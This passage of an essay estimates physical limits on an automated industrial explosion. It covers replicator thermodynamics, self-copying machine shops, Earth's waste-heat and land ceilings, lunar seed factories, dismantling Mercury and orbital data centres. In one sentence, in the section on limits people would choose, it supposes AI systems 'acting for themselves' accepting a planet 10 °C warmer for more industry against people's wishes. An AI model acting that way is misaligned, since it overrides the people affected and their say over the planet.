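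Even taken at face value, this minimum would hardly affect a factory. It depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so growing a thousand times faster raises it by only 6.9 kT per copy, or about 3 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature. That is negligible compared with the energy needed to build a robot.

Artemy Kolchinsky argues that no universal link of this kind can exist. Suppose a replicator X turns a raw material A into another X, in the reaction X + A → 2X. The exact reverse is 2X → X + A, in which two replicators must meet before one can turn back into raw material. The rate of this reverse reaction depends on how often they meet, so it can't be a fixed decay rate for each individual. Real replicators usually decay into waste instead, as a dead bacterium does, but that is a separate reaction with its own speed and heat. We therefore can't infer the minimum heat needed to make new bacteria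 from how fast they die in this way.

On this view, thermodynamics sets no general speed limit for replicators, but it does set the minimum energy needed to make their materials. That minimum and the available sunlight together limit how fast a solar-powered economy can grow.

### Making the machines smaller

Shrinking the equipment is another way to speed up copying. Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) describes a one-metre metal box containing robot arms and a full set of machine tools, all about a fifth of normal size. It weighs 50 kg, and an AI system in a distant data centre would run it.

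The estimate starts from an ordinary machine shop. A machinist would need about a year to build all the equipment in one, a figure Feynman worked out from the price of the machines and checked with a professional. If a cutting tool moves at its normal speed, it crosses a part one-fifth as long in a fifth of the time. The box also works around the clock, which makes it four times faster than a person, but Feynman assumes that its robot arms take twice as long over each job. The copying time is then

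1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years

or about five weeks. The small shops could multiply first and then build larger ones, so that most of the doublings happened at the fastest size.

The argument about distance holds for cutting metal, but not for much of industry. Feynman acknowledges that motors and ovens don't shrink well, and that a steel mill has a minimum size because a small amount of molten metal loses its heat too quickly. Each box would also need steel, lubricant and about a kilogram of other parts from outside, including all its electronics. The five weeks therefore measure how fast a machine shop can copy itself when someone else supplies the difficult parts. In the two-good economy described at the start, this is like calculating how fast machines multiply with unlimited power.

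Engineers who commented on the proposal also raised practical problems. One had worked at a company that spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to handle the exceptions. AI capable of full automation would presumably solve that. It would not answer another commenter's objection that manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they work better than steel, so a machine restricted mostly to steel would be less productive.

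Energy would also become a problem. Each box uses 3 kilowatts continuously. Carl Feynman imagines a thousand of them on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after one year and a billion after three. A billion would use 3 TW, nearly as much as the world's electricity supply, and would need about a million tonnes of electronics and other imported parts. Building enough of today's solar panels to power one box would take as much energy as the box uses in 1.6 years, or 16 times what it uses to copy itself. Building Binder's solar film and storage instead would take about ten days' worth, so five-week doubling would be much easier to sustain.

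In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested taking the idea much further by working down from ordinary tools to machines that could move individual atoms (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). Davidson and Hadshar expect such nanotechnology to be the last stage of an industrial explosion. Small objects have more surface for their volume, so they can take in materials faster relative to their weight, which is one reason bacteria multiply faster than rats.

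Some people expect very capable AI to skip large robots and go to nanotechnology. Binder's energy figures suggest that this would speed up growth less than the comparison with bacteria implies. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would still need batteries and cables, so their energy supply would take weeks to double. If they instead used sunlight where and when it fell, Binder could not rule out a doubling time of several days. That limit comes from energy alone and applies to machines no one yet knows how to build, so it is a weak basis for predicting how fast a whole economy could grow.

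## How much industry Earth's heat balance and land can hold

Earth can shed industry's waste heat only by radiating it to space. If industry releases more heat, Earth warms until its outgoing radiation has risen by the same amount.

Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so today's 20 TW comes to 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²). One petawatt would be 2 W/m² and ten petawatts would be 20. Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over the whole globe, day and night.

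### From watts to degrees

A warm body radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. To get rid of 240 W/m², Earth has to radiate as if it were at 255 K, or −18 °C. That is the temperature several kilometres up, where most of the heat escapes. Greenhouse gases keep the ground about 33 °C warmer. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, each extra watt per square metre requires a warming of

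255 / (4 × 240) = 0.27 °C

In detailed climate models, each extra watt per square metre warms the planet by about 0.3 °C if nothing else changes. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 W/m² more heat, and climate scientists estimate that, with these feedbacks included, this would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C (likely range 2.5 to 4 °C), or 0.77 °C for each watt per square metre.

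| New heat | W/m² | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1 PW | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 6 PW | 11.8 | 3.5 °C | 9 °C |
| 10 PW | 19.6 | 6 °C | 15 °C |

This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. The bottom two rows also apply a rule beyond the few degrees of warming that scientists worked it out for. Feedbacks probably get stronger as the planet heats up, so the actual warming could be greater.

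The rule fails completely once further warming no longer lets Earth shed more heat. As the oceans warm, water vapour builds up in the air and blocks more of the infrared radiation from below. A planet with oceans therefore can't radiate more than roughly 280 to 300 W/m², however warm its surface gets, until the oceans have boiled away. Earth absorbs 240 W/m² of sunlight, which leaves a margin of 40 to 60 W/m², or 20 to 30 PW over the whole planet. Clouds and dry desert air make the margin uncertain, but it is the closest thing to a hard physical limit on how much new heat an otherwise unaltered Earth could take.

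### Why the source of the energy matters

These figures are for new heat, meaning heat that would not have reached the surface without industry. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion all release new heat, and fossil fuels also add carbon dioxide. Satellites that collected sunlight and beamed the power to the ground would add new heat too, since most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth.

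Solar panels on the ground mostly move heat that sunlight would have produced anyway. Sunlight that falls on bare desert warms the sand. If a panel turns some of it into electricity, the factory that uses the electricity turns it into heat, and the total is unchanged. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. That is nearly true of wind, but for solar it leaves out the extra sunlight that dark panels absorb and pale ground would have reflected back into space.

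Consider the thin solar film described earlier, at a site that receives an average of 200 W/m² and delivers 40. If the film reflects 10 percentage points less of the sunlight than the ground did, it absorbs an extra 20 W/m². In general,

new heat per watt delivered = fall in reflectivity / share of sunlight delivered = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

At that rate, solar power adds half as much heat as fusion for the same output. The ratio depends heavily on what the film covers. Bright sand reflects about 40% of sunlight. A film that reflected 15% would absorb an extra 50 W/m² there, so it would heat the planet more than a fusion plant delivering the same power. Forest reflects about 15%, so the film would add almost no heat there. Open sea reflects about 6%, so covering it would cool the planet slightly. The sunniest, emptiest places are therefore the worst for the heat balance. These surface figures somewhat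 overstate the effect, because air and clouds absorb part of the light that the ground reflects.

Better design could avoid much of the extra heating from dark solar film. About a fifth of the energy in sunlight arrives at infrared wavelengths too long for a silicon cell to use, and a coating could reflect it. Builders could also lay white sheeting on nearby ground. If the sheeting raised reflectivity by 40 percentage points, a quarter of a square metre would offset the extra 20 W from each square metre of film. More efficient cells also help because they deliver more power for the same darkening.

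Industry also has to spread out its heat. An industrial region the size of India that used 1 PW would release about 300 W/m², more than it receives from the sun. Winds would carry the heat away, but the region would still be much hotter than the global average suggests. Solar power would cause the same problem if long cables brought it all to one place, which is another reason to build factories among the panels.

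If fusion worked, a growing non-solar economy would reach the heat limit long before it ran out of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate how much energy is left in each kind of fuel. At 1 PW, all the coal, oil and gas they count would last 20 years, and the uranium would last about two months in today's kind of reactor. The deuterium in seawater, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, would last 500 million years.

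### How much land the panels need

Solar power runs into a different limit, because it needs so much space. Land covers 149 million square kilometres, so at 40 watts per square metre the most it could deliver is

40 × 1.49 × 10^14 = 6.0 PW

This estimate is somewhat too high. Average sunlight over land is about 185 W/m² instead of 200, which lowers the total to 5.5 PW. Ice sheets cover a tenth of the land, and leaving them out lowers the total to about 5 PW. The film would also have to share the ground with the mines, factories and roads that used its power.

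| Area covered with film | Million km² | Power at 40 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Sahara | 9 | 0.4 PW |
| All barren land, roughly | 25 | 1 PW |
| Barren land and half of all farmland | 49 | 2 PW |
| All land | 149 | 6 PW |
| All land and sea | 510 | 20 PW |

One petawatt therefore takes about as much space as all the world's deserts and bare rock. Beyond that, film would start to replace farms, pasture and wild land.

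Farmland might be the easier of these to give up. Crops and pasture take up about 48 million square kilometres, yet the food that 8 billion people eat provides less than 1 TW. If factories could turn electricity into food at only 5% efficiency, feeding everyone would take about 16 TW, less than 2% of a petawatt. Nobody makes a full human diet this way now, and many people would object to losing the countryside even if they still had enough food.

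Wild land is harder to replace, because nobody can manufacture a rainforest. Clearing forests would also release the carbon in their trees and soil. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, calculates that the world's plants and plankton capture about 140 TW, a little under half of it in the oceans. An industry of 1 PW would use about seven times as much energy as all those plants and plankton capture.

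The oceans offer more than twice as much space as the land, and floating film wouldn't darken their surface. But a film weighing 100 grams per square metre probably wouldn't survive storms, salt and waves. Floating film would also shade the plankton on which most sea life depends. Covering a tenth of the ocean would yield 1.4 PW, enough to double what the deserts could supply. Some of that space might come from the calm, nutrient-poor waters in the middle of the ocean basins, where relatively little grows.

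More efficient panels would get more power from the same land. The film converts 25% of sunlight, while the theoretical maximum for a cell with two absorbing layers is about 46%. At that maximum, with the same losses to dust and wiring, panels covering all land could supply 11 PW. Real panels would fall short of that, so 6 to 8 PW is a more sensible upper bound for solar power on land, and reaching it would require people to give up nearly all land.

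### Published ceilings, from ten terawatts to boiling oceans

Estimates of Earth's capacity differ by a factor of more than 40,000, mostly because they use different definitions of too hot.

Freitas, who studies nanotechnology, estimated how many microscopic robots the planet could keep running. He takes 1 PW as a "fairly liberal" maximum and cites speculation among climatologists that 2 PW might melt the polar ice caps. Divided among 10 billion people, 1 PW is 100 kilowatts each, enough for about 10 kg of active nanorobots per person. He also suggests that people might insist on a much lower limit of around 10 TW, roughly what the world used in 1998. The world now uses more than that, and the direct heat has had almost no effect on global temperature, so 10 TW is too cautious as a limit on heat alone. The 1 PW figure is still reasonable, since current climate estimates suggest that releasing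 that much heat would cause about 1.5 °C of warming.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates how fast runaway nanorobots could turn all living matter into copies of themselves. If building each kilogram of nanorobots released 100 MJ of heat, and they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4 °C, they would need about 20 months. Those figures imply a heat output of 10 PW, but the calculation leaves out greenhouse gases and feedbacks. With them included, about 2.6 PW would eventually warm the planet by 4 °C.

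The study also shows how a heat limit changes growth. Suppose the robots can copy themselves every 100 seconds and have to keep the planet below 300 K. They reach the limit when they have converted only 0.001% of living matter, 17 doublings short of converting all of it. From then on their total heat output can't rise, so their stock grows by a steady amount each month instead of a steady percentage, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. An industry at Earth's limit could likewise keep accumulating buildings and equipment for a long time, as long as it didn't run them all at once.

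Efficiency matters for the same reason. Freitas considers nanorobots that give off 0.1 MJ per kilogram, a thousand times less, which could do the same work a thousand times faster at the same temperature. A limit on power therefore sets a fixed limit on output only if the energy needed for each job stays the same.

Shulman's figure of 5–10% of incoming sunlight is 10 to 20 PW. Generating that much power from fusion would eventually warm the planet by about 15 °C at the lower end, and at the upper end would come close to the point at which the oceans could no longer cool themselves. The solar film would have to cover between half and all of Earth's surface to supply the same power. Because reaching this range would require much better solar cells, large-scale cooling, or people willing to live on a very different planet, it is better read as an upper limit than as the level at which growth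 is likely to stop.

The highest published figures come from calculating when Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. In an argument described by UC San Diego, physicist Tom Murphy assumes that energy use starts at 18 TW and grows tenfold each century. It would reach 1,000 TW by 2200, and in 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that hits Earth. The surface would boil soon afterwards. Tenfold growth per century is 2.3% a year, a little below the 2.9% a year at which American energy use has grown since 1650, according to Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). Murphy presents the result as an extrapolation to show that growth can't continue at the historical rate.

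Nachtrieb, of MIT's business school, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, call the same threshold the "Kelvin Limit". They calculate the power at which it occurs from

limit = absorbed sunlight × ((373 / T₀)⁴ − 1)

where 373 K is the boiling point of water and T₀ is Earth's temperature now. Their answer works out at about 440 PW. To get it, T₀ has to be about 255 K, the temperature of the layer high in the air from which heat escapes. Comparing that layer with boiling water at the surface mixes two different places. Using the actual average surface temperature, 288 K, gives about 220 PW, which also fits Murphy's timing.

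Both figures are still about ten times too high to be useful as limits, because neither calculation allows for the extra water vapour. At 20 to 30 PW, the oceans would no longer be able to cool themselves. People would be in danger much earlier. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before the surface reached 373 K.

The paper's best-known number, 67 years to the Kelvin Limit, also depends on an unlikely growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith assume that the world's entire energy supply grows by 15% a year from the start. Data centres' electricity use has grown by about that much annually over the last five years, but data centres use only 1.5% of the world's electricity. The whole energy supply could grow that fast in an industrial explosion, but the growth of data centres is no evidence that it will.

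The same reasoning applies to any inhabited planet. Simple climate models suggest that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grew by about 1% a year, waste heat would make it uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. At that rate, Earth's energy use would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 years, from 20 TW to 420,000 TW.

### The claim that Earth has 6.5 years left

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a much more alarming figure in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, predicting that accumulating heat will breach a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. If AI's waste heat could do that, industry would already be close to its limit, without room for even one doubling.

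The calculation has two steps. Zhu and Zhu take the planet to be 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming and multiply this by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree:

0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10^23 J per °C = 1.42 × 10^23 J

They then divide by Earth's energy imbalance, which is the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates. The imbalance is now 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10^22 J a year:

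1.42 × 10^23 / 2.19 × 10^22 = 6.5 years

The 6.5-year calculation includes no growth rate for AI or industry and holds the imbalance at its current level. Nearly all of that imbalance is heat from sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases, not heat from machines, although the paper calls it waste heat. In a third paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) put all the heat that people release directly at 6.0 × 10^20 J a year, or one thirty-sixth of the imbalance. If people stopped releasing that heat while greenhouse gases stayed the same, the 6.5 years would become about 6.7.

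Part II also describes a runaway scenario in which heat from computing shortens the period to four or five years. It again gives no growth rate, but one can be calculated from the paper's numbers. To use up the remaining heat in five years, computing would have to add an average of about 200 TW, ten times the world's present energy use. Data centres now use about 0.05 TW, so their power use would have to double every four months for five years, starting immediately. Using up the heat in four years would take an average of 430 TW.

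The paper's proposed remedy has the same flaw. In its most hopeful scenario, AI makes the economy so efficient that Earth's heat imbalance falls to zero and then turns negative. But cutting waste heat could remove at most a thirty-sixth of the imbalance. The rest of the reduction would have to come from weakening the greenhouse effect, which the paper mentions without explaining how to do it.

The date is plausible, since many climate scientists expect greenhouse gases to push long-term average warming past 1.5 °C around 2030. But 1.5 °C is a target that governments agreed on, and the risk of serious damage rises gradually both below and above it. The papers don't show that Earth's ecosystems would collapse at 1.5 °C, and they provide very little information about how much industry the planet can hold.

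The heat capacity in the calculation can be used to estimate how quickly a much larger industry would warm the planet. Ten petawatts of new heat is 3.2 × 10^23 J a year, enough to raise the temperature by about 0.7 °C in the first year and about 3 °C in five. The full 15 °C would take several decades because the oceans absorb so much heat. Because the warming would lag, industry could exceed a long-term limit for a few years, but not for a generation.

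### Raising the ceiling

Several kinds of cooling could allow industry to release more heat. A sunshade's effect is the simplest to calculate. Earth absorbs about 120 PW of sunlight, so blocking 1% of it would offset 1.2 PW of new heat, and offsetting 10 PW would require blocking about 8%.

Freitas rejects giant orbiting sunscreens, arguing that they would devastate photosynthesis without reducing surface heat much. This objection is reasonable for a shade that blocks a large fraction of sunlight, but much weaker for one that blocks 1%, which is less than the difference in sunlight between two neighbouring towns. A shade could also block mainly infrared light, which carries about half of the sun's energy and which plants don't use for photosynthesis.

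A sunshade's size is the greater difficulty. A shade that blocked 1% of sunlight would cover at least 1.3 million square kilometres, and at 10 grams per square metre it would weigh 13 million tonnes, thousands of times the mass that rockets now launch in a year. A civilisation able to build one would already have most of what it needed to start industry in space.

Putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would be far easier. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by around half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could do the same deliberately. The particles fall out within a couple of years, so the flights would have to continue for as long as industry ran at full power. If a war or an accident interrupted them, decades of suppressed warming would arrive within a few years. The particles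 would also change rainfall, and larger amounts would cool less per tonne because the particles tend to clump together.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air would offset industry's heat by letting more heat escape to space. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps a little over 2 W/m², about the same as 1.1 PW of new heat. Removing all of it would therefore let an industry of about 1 PW run without causing more warming than this gas does now. Since the oceans would release some of what they have absorbed, machines would need to capture about 2 trillion tonnes. At 7 gigajoules a tonne, typical of present designs, that would take 1.4 × 10^22 J, or about five months of a 1 PW industry's entire output. Finding somewhere to store that much gas would probably be harder than powering the machines.

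This method can't go much further. Plants need carbon dioxide, and without any greenhouse gases the planet would freeze unless industry replaced the lost heat. Freitas calculates that if Earth had no atmosphere, industry could release about 20 PW and keep the surface at its present average temperature, though such a planet would suit only machines.

If all sunlight were blocked and the atmosphere stayed as it is, Earth could radiate about 120 PW of industrial heat at today's temperature. That is six times the most that solar film could supply from the whole surface, but it would require replacing the sun with fusion plants and lighting every field with lamps. Cooling the planet could plausibly raise the limit on new heat from about 1 PW to several petawatts while keeping the world recognisable. Reaching 10 PW would mean managing the climate permanently, with little margin for error.

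### Limits that people would choose

Most of these ceilings depend on what people want to preserve. The table shows how much new heat each goal would allow, assuming 0.77 °C of warming for each watt per square metre and no cooling measures unless stated.

| What has to stay true | Most new heat allowed |
|---|---|
| Industrial heat adds less than 0.1 °C | 0.07 PW |
| It adds less than 1.5 °C | 1 PW |
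| It adds less than 4 °C | 2.6 PW |
| The oceans can still cool themselves | 20 to 30 PW |
| Today's temperature, with all sunlight blocked | 120 PW |

Only the last two rows describe physical limits. The others describe limits that people would choose, and a government already struggling with greenhouse warming might choose a lower figure than any of these. Solar power would allow roughly twice as much industry in each of the first three rows if panels lowered reflectivity by 10 percentage points, and more if builders chose more reflective colours. But at 2 PW solar power would already compete with farms for land, and at 5 PW it would take up almost all the land outside the ice sheets.

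A society that wanted to keep its forests, most of its farmland and a climate similar to today's would probably stop at around 1 PW, or 50 times present energy use. One that moved food production indoors, used some of the ocean and deliberately cooled the planet might reach 3 to 6 PW. Reaching 10 PW is possible, but it would require both fusion and solar power, constant cooling and the loss of most wild places.

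How much industrial heat Earth ends up with could depend as much on who decides as on the physics. Factories and data centres can work in temperatures that would kill a person outdoors, and robots don't need forests. The owners of machines, or AI systems acting for themselves, might accept a planet 10 °C warmer in return for several times as much industry. People would be unlikely to agree to that if they had a say. Countries would also have to agree on a limit, because each keeps what its own factories produce while the heat warms all the others. A limit of 1 PW would need something like a treaty that divided the heat between countries, with satellites to measure which ones exceeded their share.

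## What dates the estimates imply, and whether industry could leave sooner

On Binder's central estimates, a fully automated economy would take 10 to 13 years to grow from 20 TW to 1 PW, and 13 to 17 years to reach 6 PW. The first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3, because today's economy has to change what it makes. If each later doubling takes between 12 and 20 months, then

years to reach n doublings = 4.3 + 2.3 + (n − 2) × later doubling time

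Reaching one petawatt takes 5.6 doublings, so with 12-month doublings it comes after 6.6 + 3.6 = 10.2 years. The table shows the same calculation for the levels at which heat and land could stop growth, and adds a much faster and a much slower case.

| Power use | Later doublings take 12 months | Later doublings take 20 months | Every doubling takes 10–30 days | Growth of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
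| 1 PW | 10 years | 13 years | 2–6 months | 198 years |
| 3 PW | 12 years | 15 years | 2–7 months | 253 years |
| 6 PW | 13 years | 17 years | 3–8 months | 288 years |
| 10 PW | 14 years | 18 years | 3–9 months | 314 years |

The times in the 10–30 day column start from a later date than those in the previous two columns. Doubling that fast requires Binder's one-year solar film and equally light factories, which nobody can build yet. If engineers could build both five years after full automation, industry would have doubled only 1.3 times by then, but it would reach 6 PW within another seven months.

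The 12- and 20-month columns apply an American model to the whole world, but other countries start with a different mix of industries. China, which makes about half the world's steel, might change over faster, while a country with few machine-tool makers might take longer. If only the United States grew this way, it would start from roughly 3 TW instead of 20 TW and would need 2.7 more doublings to reach any row of the table, which adds about three to five years. Hesitant investors and slow permits could add another five years.

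Binder remarks that capable enough AI might arrive in 2030 or 2050, which suggests rough calendar dates. If full automation came in 2030, industry would reach 1 PW in 2040–43 and 6 PW in 2043–47. If it came in 2050, those dates would be 20 years later. Full automation also needs capable robots, so it could come some years after the AI.

### The energy needed to leave Earth

Nobody has to wait for Earth to fill up before launching things. To escape Earth's gravity, an object has to leave the ground at about 11.2 kilometres a second. Each kilogram then carries

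½ × 11,200² = 63 million joules, or 63 MJ

Rockets use far more energy than this. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives figures for Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing. Each launch burns about 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane to carry 150 tonnes to low orbit. Roughly a fifth of the propellant is methane, which releases 50 MJ per kilogram, so the rocket uses about 330 MJ for each kilogram it delivers. Each kilogram of payload gains only about 33 MJ, an efficiency of 10%.

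At that efficiency, escaping Earth takes 630 MJ per kilogram. One per cent of today's power use is 0.2 TW, or 6.3 × 10^18 joules a year, which is enough to send away 10 million tonnes. Rockets now launch a few thousand tonnes a year. The energy supply therefore would not prevent industry from leaving early.

Launch price is a much bigger obstacle. At today's price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, launching 10 million tonnes a year would cost $15 trillion, about an eighth of world output. Forethought estimates that propellant and ground operations set a floor of about $13 per kilogram, which would reduce the cost to $130 billion a year. Launching that mass even to low orbit would take 67,000 Starship flights a year, and American regulators currently allow 145.

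Launching finished factories would also be a poor use of energy. Making a kilogram of steel takes about 13 MJ, and sending it away from Earth takes nearly 50 times as much. Escaping the Moon takes only about 3 MJ per kilogram, before losses. It would make more sense to send a small set of machines that could build the rest from local rock.

### Factories that start from a small seed

In 1980, a summer study for NASA designed such a set of machines for the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design, which starts with a 100-tonne "seed" factory. Paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would then dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring soil to a chemical plant, which would use acid to extract metals and other elements. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7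 megawatts. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own parts annually.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculate that if the factory put all its output into growth, it could produce a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than 4 billion tonnes a year after 18, roughly as much as all human industry made at the time. This assumes that all existing machines work together on each new unit, so that it is finished sooner and can help build the next. The doubling time is then about eight months. If each unit built its own copy alone, doubling would take a year, and output after 18 years would be 13 million tonnes a year, or 300 times less.

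The copying time is also the least supported number in the design. Freitas and Zachary chose one year as a trial value, and they chose a mass of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much. They present the design as a proof of principle.

Self-copying would save a lot of time even at a slower pace. Freitas and Merkle describe a NASA working group's example in which the goal is to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the plant could double every year, it could multiply for 12 years, then switch to making solar cells and finish less than 14 years after starting.

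The hard part is closure, which means making every part of the system from local materials. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. This is very easy, but only because someone else has already built almost all of the new robot. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later study of lunar factories, treats near-complete closure as the most critical requirement, since the factory also has to make the tools that make its parts.

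Earlier studies of space manufacturing, which Freitas and Zachary cite, expected 90–96% closure. The rest would be light items that are hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. A factory that makes 100 tonnes a year could easily import 4% of its output, but at 4 billion tonnes a year that would mean importing 160 million tonnes, 16 times what 1% of today's power could launch. A seed that still needs parts from Earth can therefore start sooner, but eventually it can grow only as fast as Earth's factories and rockets can supply it.

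*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first load would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would operate despite a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. These machines would build a cruder second generation from poor alloys, 2.5 times as heavy for the same job. Later generations would improve, much as industry has since the 1700s. Electronics would still come from Earth until the fifth generation could make its own chips.

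They expect this to take about 20 years. In the faster version, Earth sends a total of 41 tonnes, which grow into 40,000 tonnes of equipment with 100,000 robots. In the slower one, 12 tonnes grow into 156 tonnes with 60 robots.

The result depends heavily on how fast the machines can make parts. The model assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10–0.15 kg. At the slower speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Casting parts in moulds could solve this, and full automation would remove the need for remote operators. Metzger and colleagues did not estimate the cost of developing the technology. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing it and building a crewed lunar outpost would together cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries that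 run the International Space Station.

### Taking Mercury apart

The most ambitious seed study, *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), describes a way to capture nearly all of the sun's output. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that throw rock into space, where other machines turn it into more solar collectors. These send power back to Mercury, and the cycle repeats until the planet is gone and the collectors surround the sun, forming a Dyson swarm. This takes 31 years, and most of the planet disappears in the last four.

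Growth is fast because, in the first five-year cycle, one square kilometre of collectors supplies enough power to lift material for about 670. Sunlight near Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the system turns a third of it into usable power, so the first array supplies 3 GW. A tenth of that goes into lifting material. Leaving Mercury takes 9 MJ per kilogram, so the machines can lift 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

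In this model, the collector area grows 670-fold in each five-year construction cycle, which is more than nine doublings. Some people who discuss the model treat the five years as a doubling time, which makes it look very cautious. The collectors would supply over 1 PW after two cycles and cover more than the whole sphere around the sun after six. Over the full 31 years, their area doubles about every seven months.

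That is faster than Binder's estimates for an economy using today's methods, because the calculation counts the energy for lifting and processing rock but not the time and material needed to multiply the excavators, launchers and factories. Including factories and delays more than doubled Binder's estimate of the doubling time for a solar power system on Earth. If everything on and around Mercury doubled once a year instead of every seven months, building the swarm would take about 55 years.

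### Data centres in orbit as a present-day test

Several companies already want to move data centres into orbit while Earth still has plenty of room. Data centres are good candidates because they need a lot of electricity and can send their product, information, by radio or laser. A solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight, and Forethought estimates that it produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. An orbiting data centre's waste heat also goes into space instead of the atmosphere.

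On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied for permission to operate such a system, according to a notice from the FCC, the agency that licenses American satellites. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) reports that the application covers up to a million satellites, about a hundred times as many as the company was already operating. The business case depends on Starship. IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* quotes SpaceX's claim that such rockets could put "millions of tons of mass per year" into orbit.

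According to Space Connect, SpaceX calculates that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 GW of computing annually. At 200 tonnes per launch, that would take 5,000 flights a year, or about 14 a day. SpaceX thinks Starship could eventually fly every hour, and that launches from Earth could add as much as 1 TW of computing a year.

Independent estimates put the satellites' weight per kilowatt higher than SpaceX does. The consultancy BCG expects launching 1 GW to cost about $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which implies 50 kilowatts per tonne. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 launches carry 4 GW, or about 24 kilowatts per tonne. At that weight, SpaceX's 100 GW would take over 4 million tonnes a year. Launch energy would still be modest, because a satellite that heavy would generate as much energy as its rocket burned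 in five months, or in 38 days if SpaceX is right about the weight.

Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and existing laser links between satellites are too slow for this. According to Forethought, Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites in clusters, a kilometre or less from one another, where each pair of links might carry 1–2 terabits a second. Google also exposed one of its AI chips to about 20 times the radiation it would receive in five years behind shielding, and found no permanent faults. Even so, Forethought expects the first orbital data centres to run finished models rather than train new ones.

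Forethought compares the cost of running 1 GW of computing for five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case.

| Where the data centre is | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| On Earth, off the grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
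| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Orbit therefore becomes competitive at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the present price. Forethought calculates that Starship would reach that price if each of its two stages flew about ten times. If SpaceX could reuse only the lower stage, the price would stay near $230. By early 2026 the company had flown the rocket 11 times and reused one lower stage, but it had not recovered an upper stage for reuse. The cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers.

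Other analysts give different thresholds. In March, SatNews (2026) reported an estimate by the bank BNP Paribas that launch prices have to fall below about $300 per kilogram. The bank estimates that, at current prices, 1 GW costs over $100 billion in orbit, compared with about $50 billion on the ground. BCG expects orbital computing to cost 1.5 times as much as computing on Earth even after five to ten years of progress.

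BCG's forecast looks much more pessimistic than Forethought's, and much of the difference comes from the price of launch. BCG's realistic case lowers that price by only two-thirds, to about $500 per kilogram. In its more aggressive case, where Starship works as planned, computing in orbit costs 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as on Earth. In Forethought's middle case, it is about 5% cheaper than the best option on the ground. Different assumptions about repairs could easily account for that gap. Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit, so at the failure rate Meta has seen in one of its clusters, about 9% a year, a satellite fleet would lose 38% of its computing in five years.

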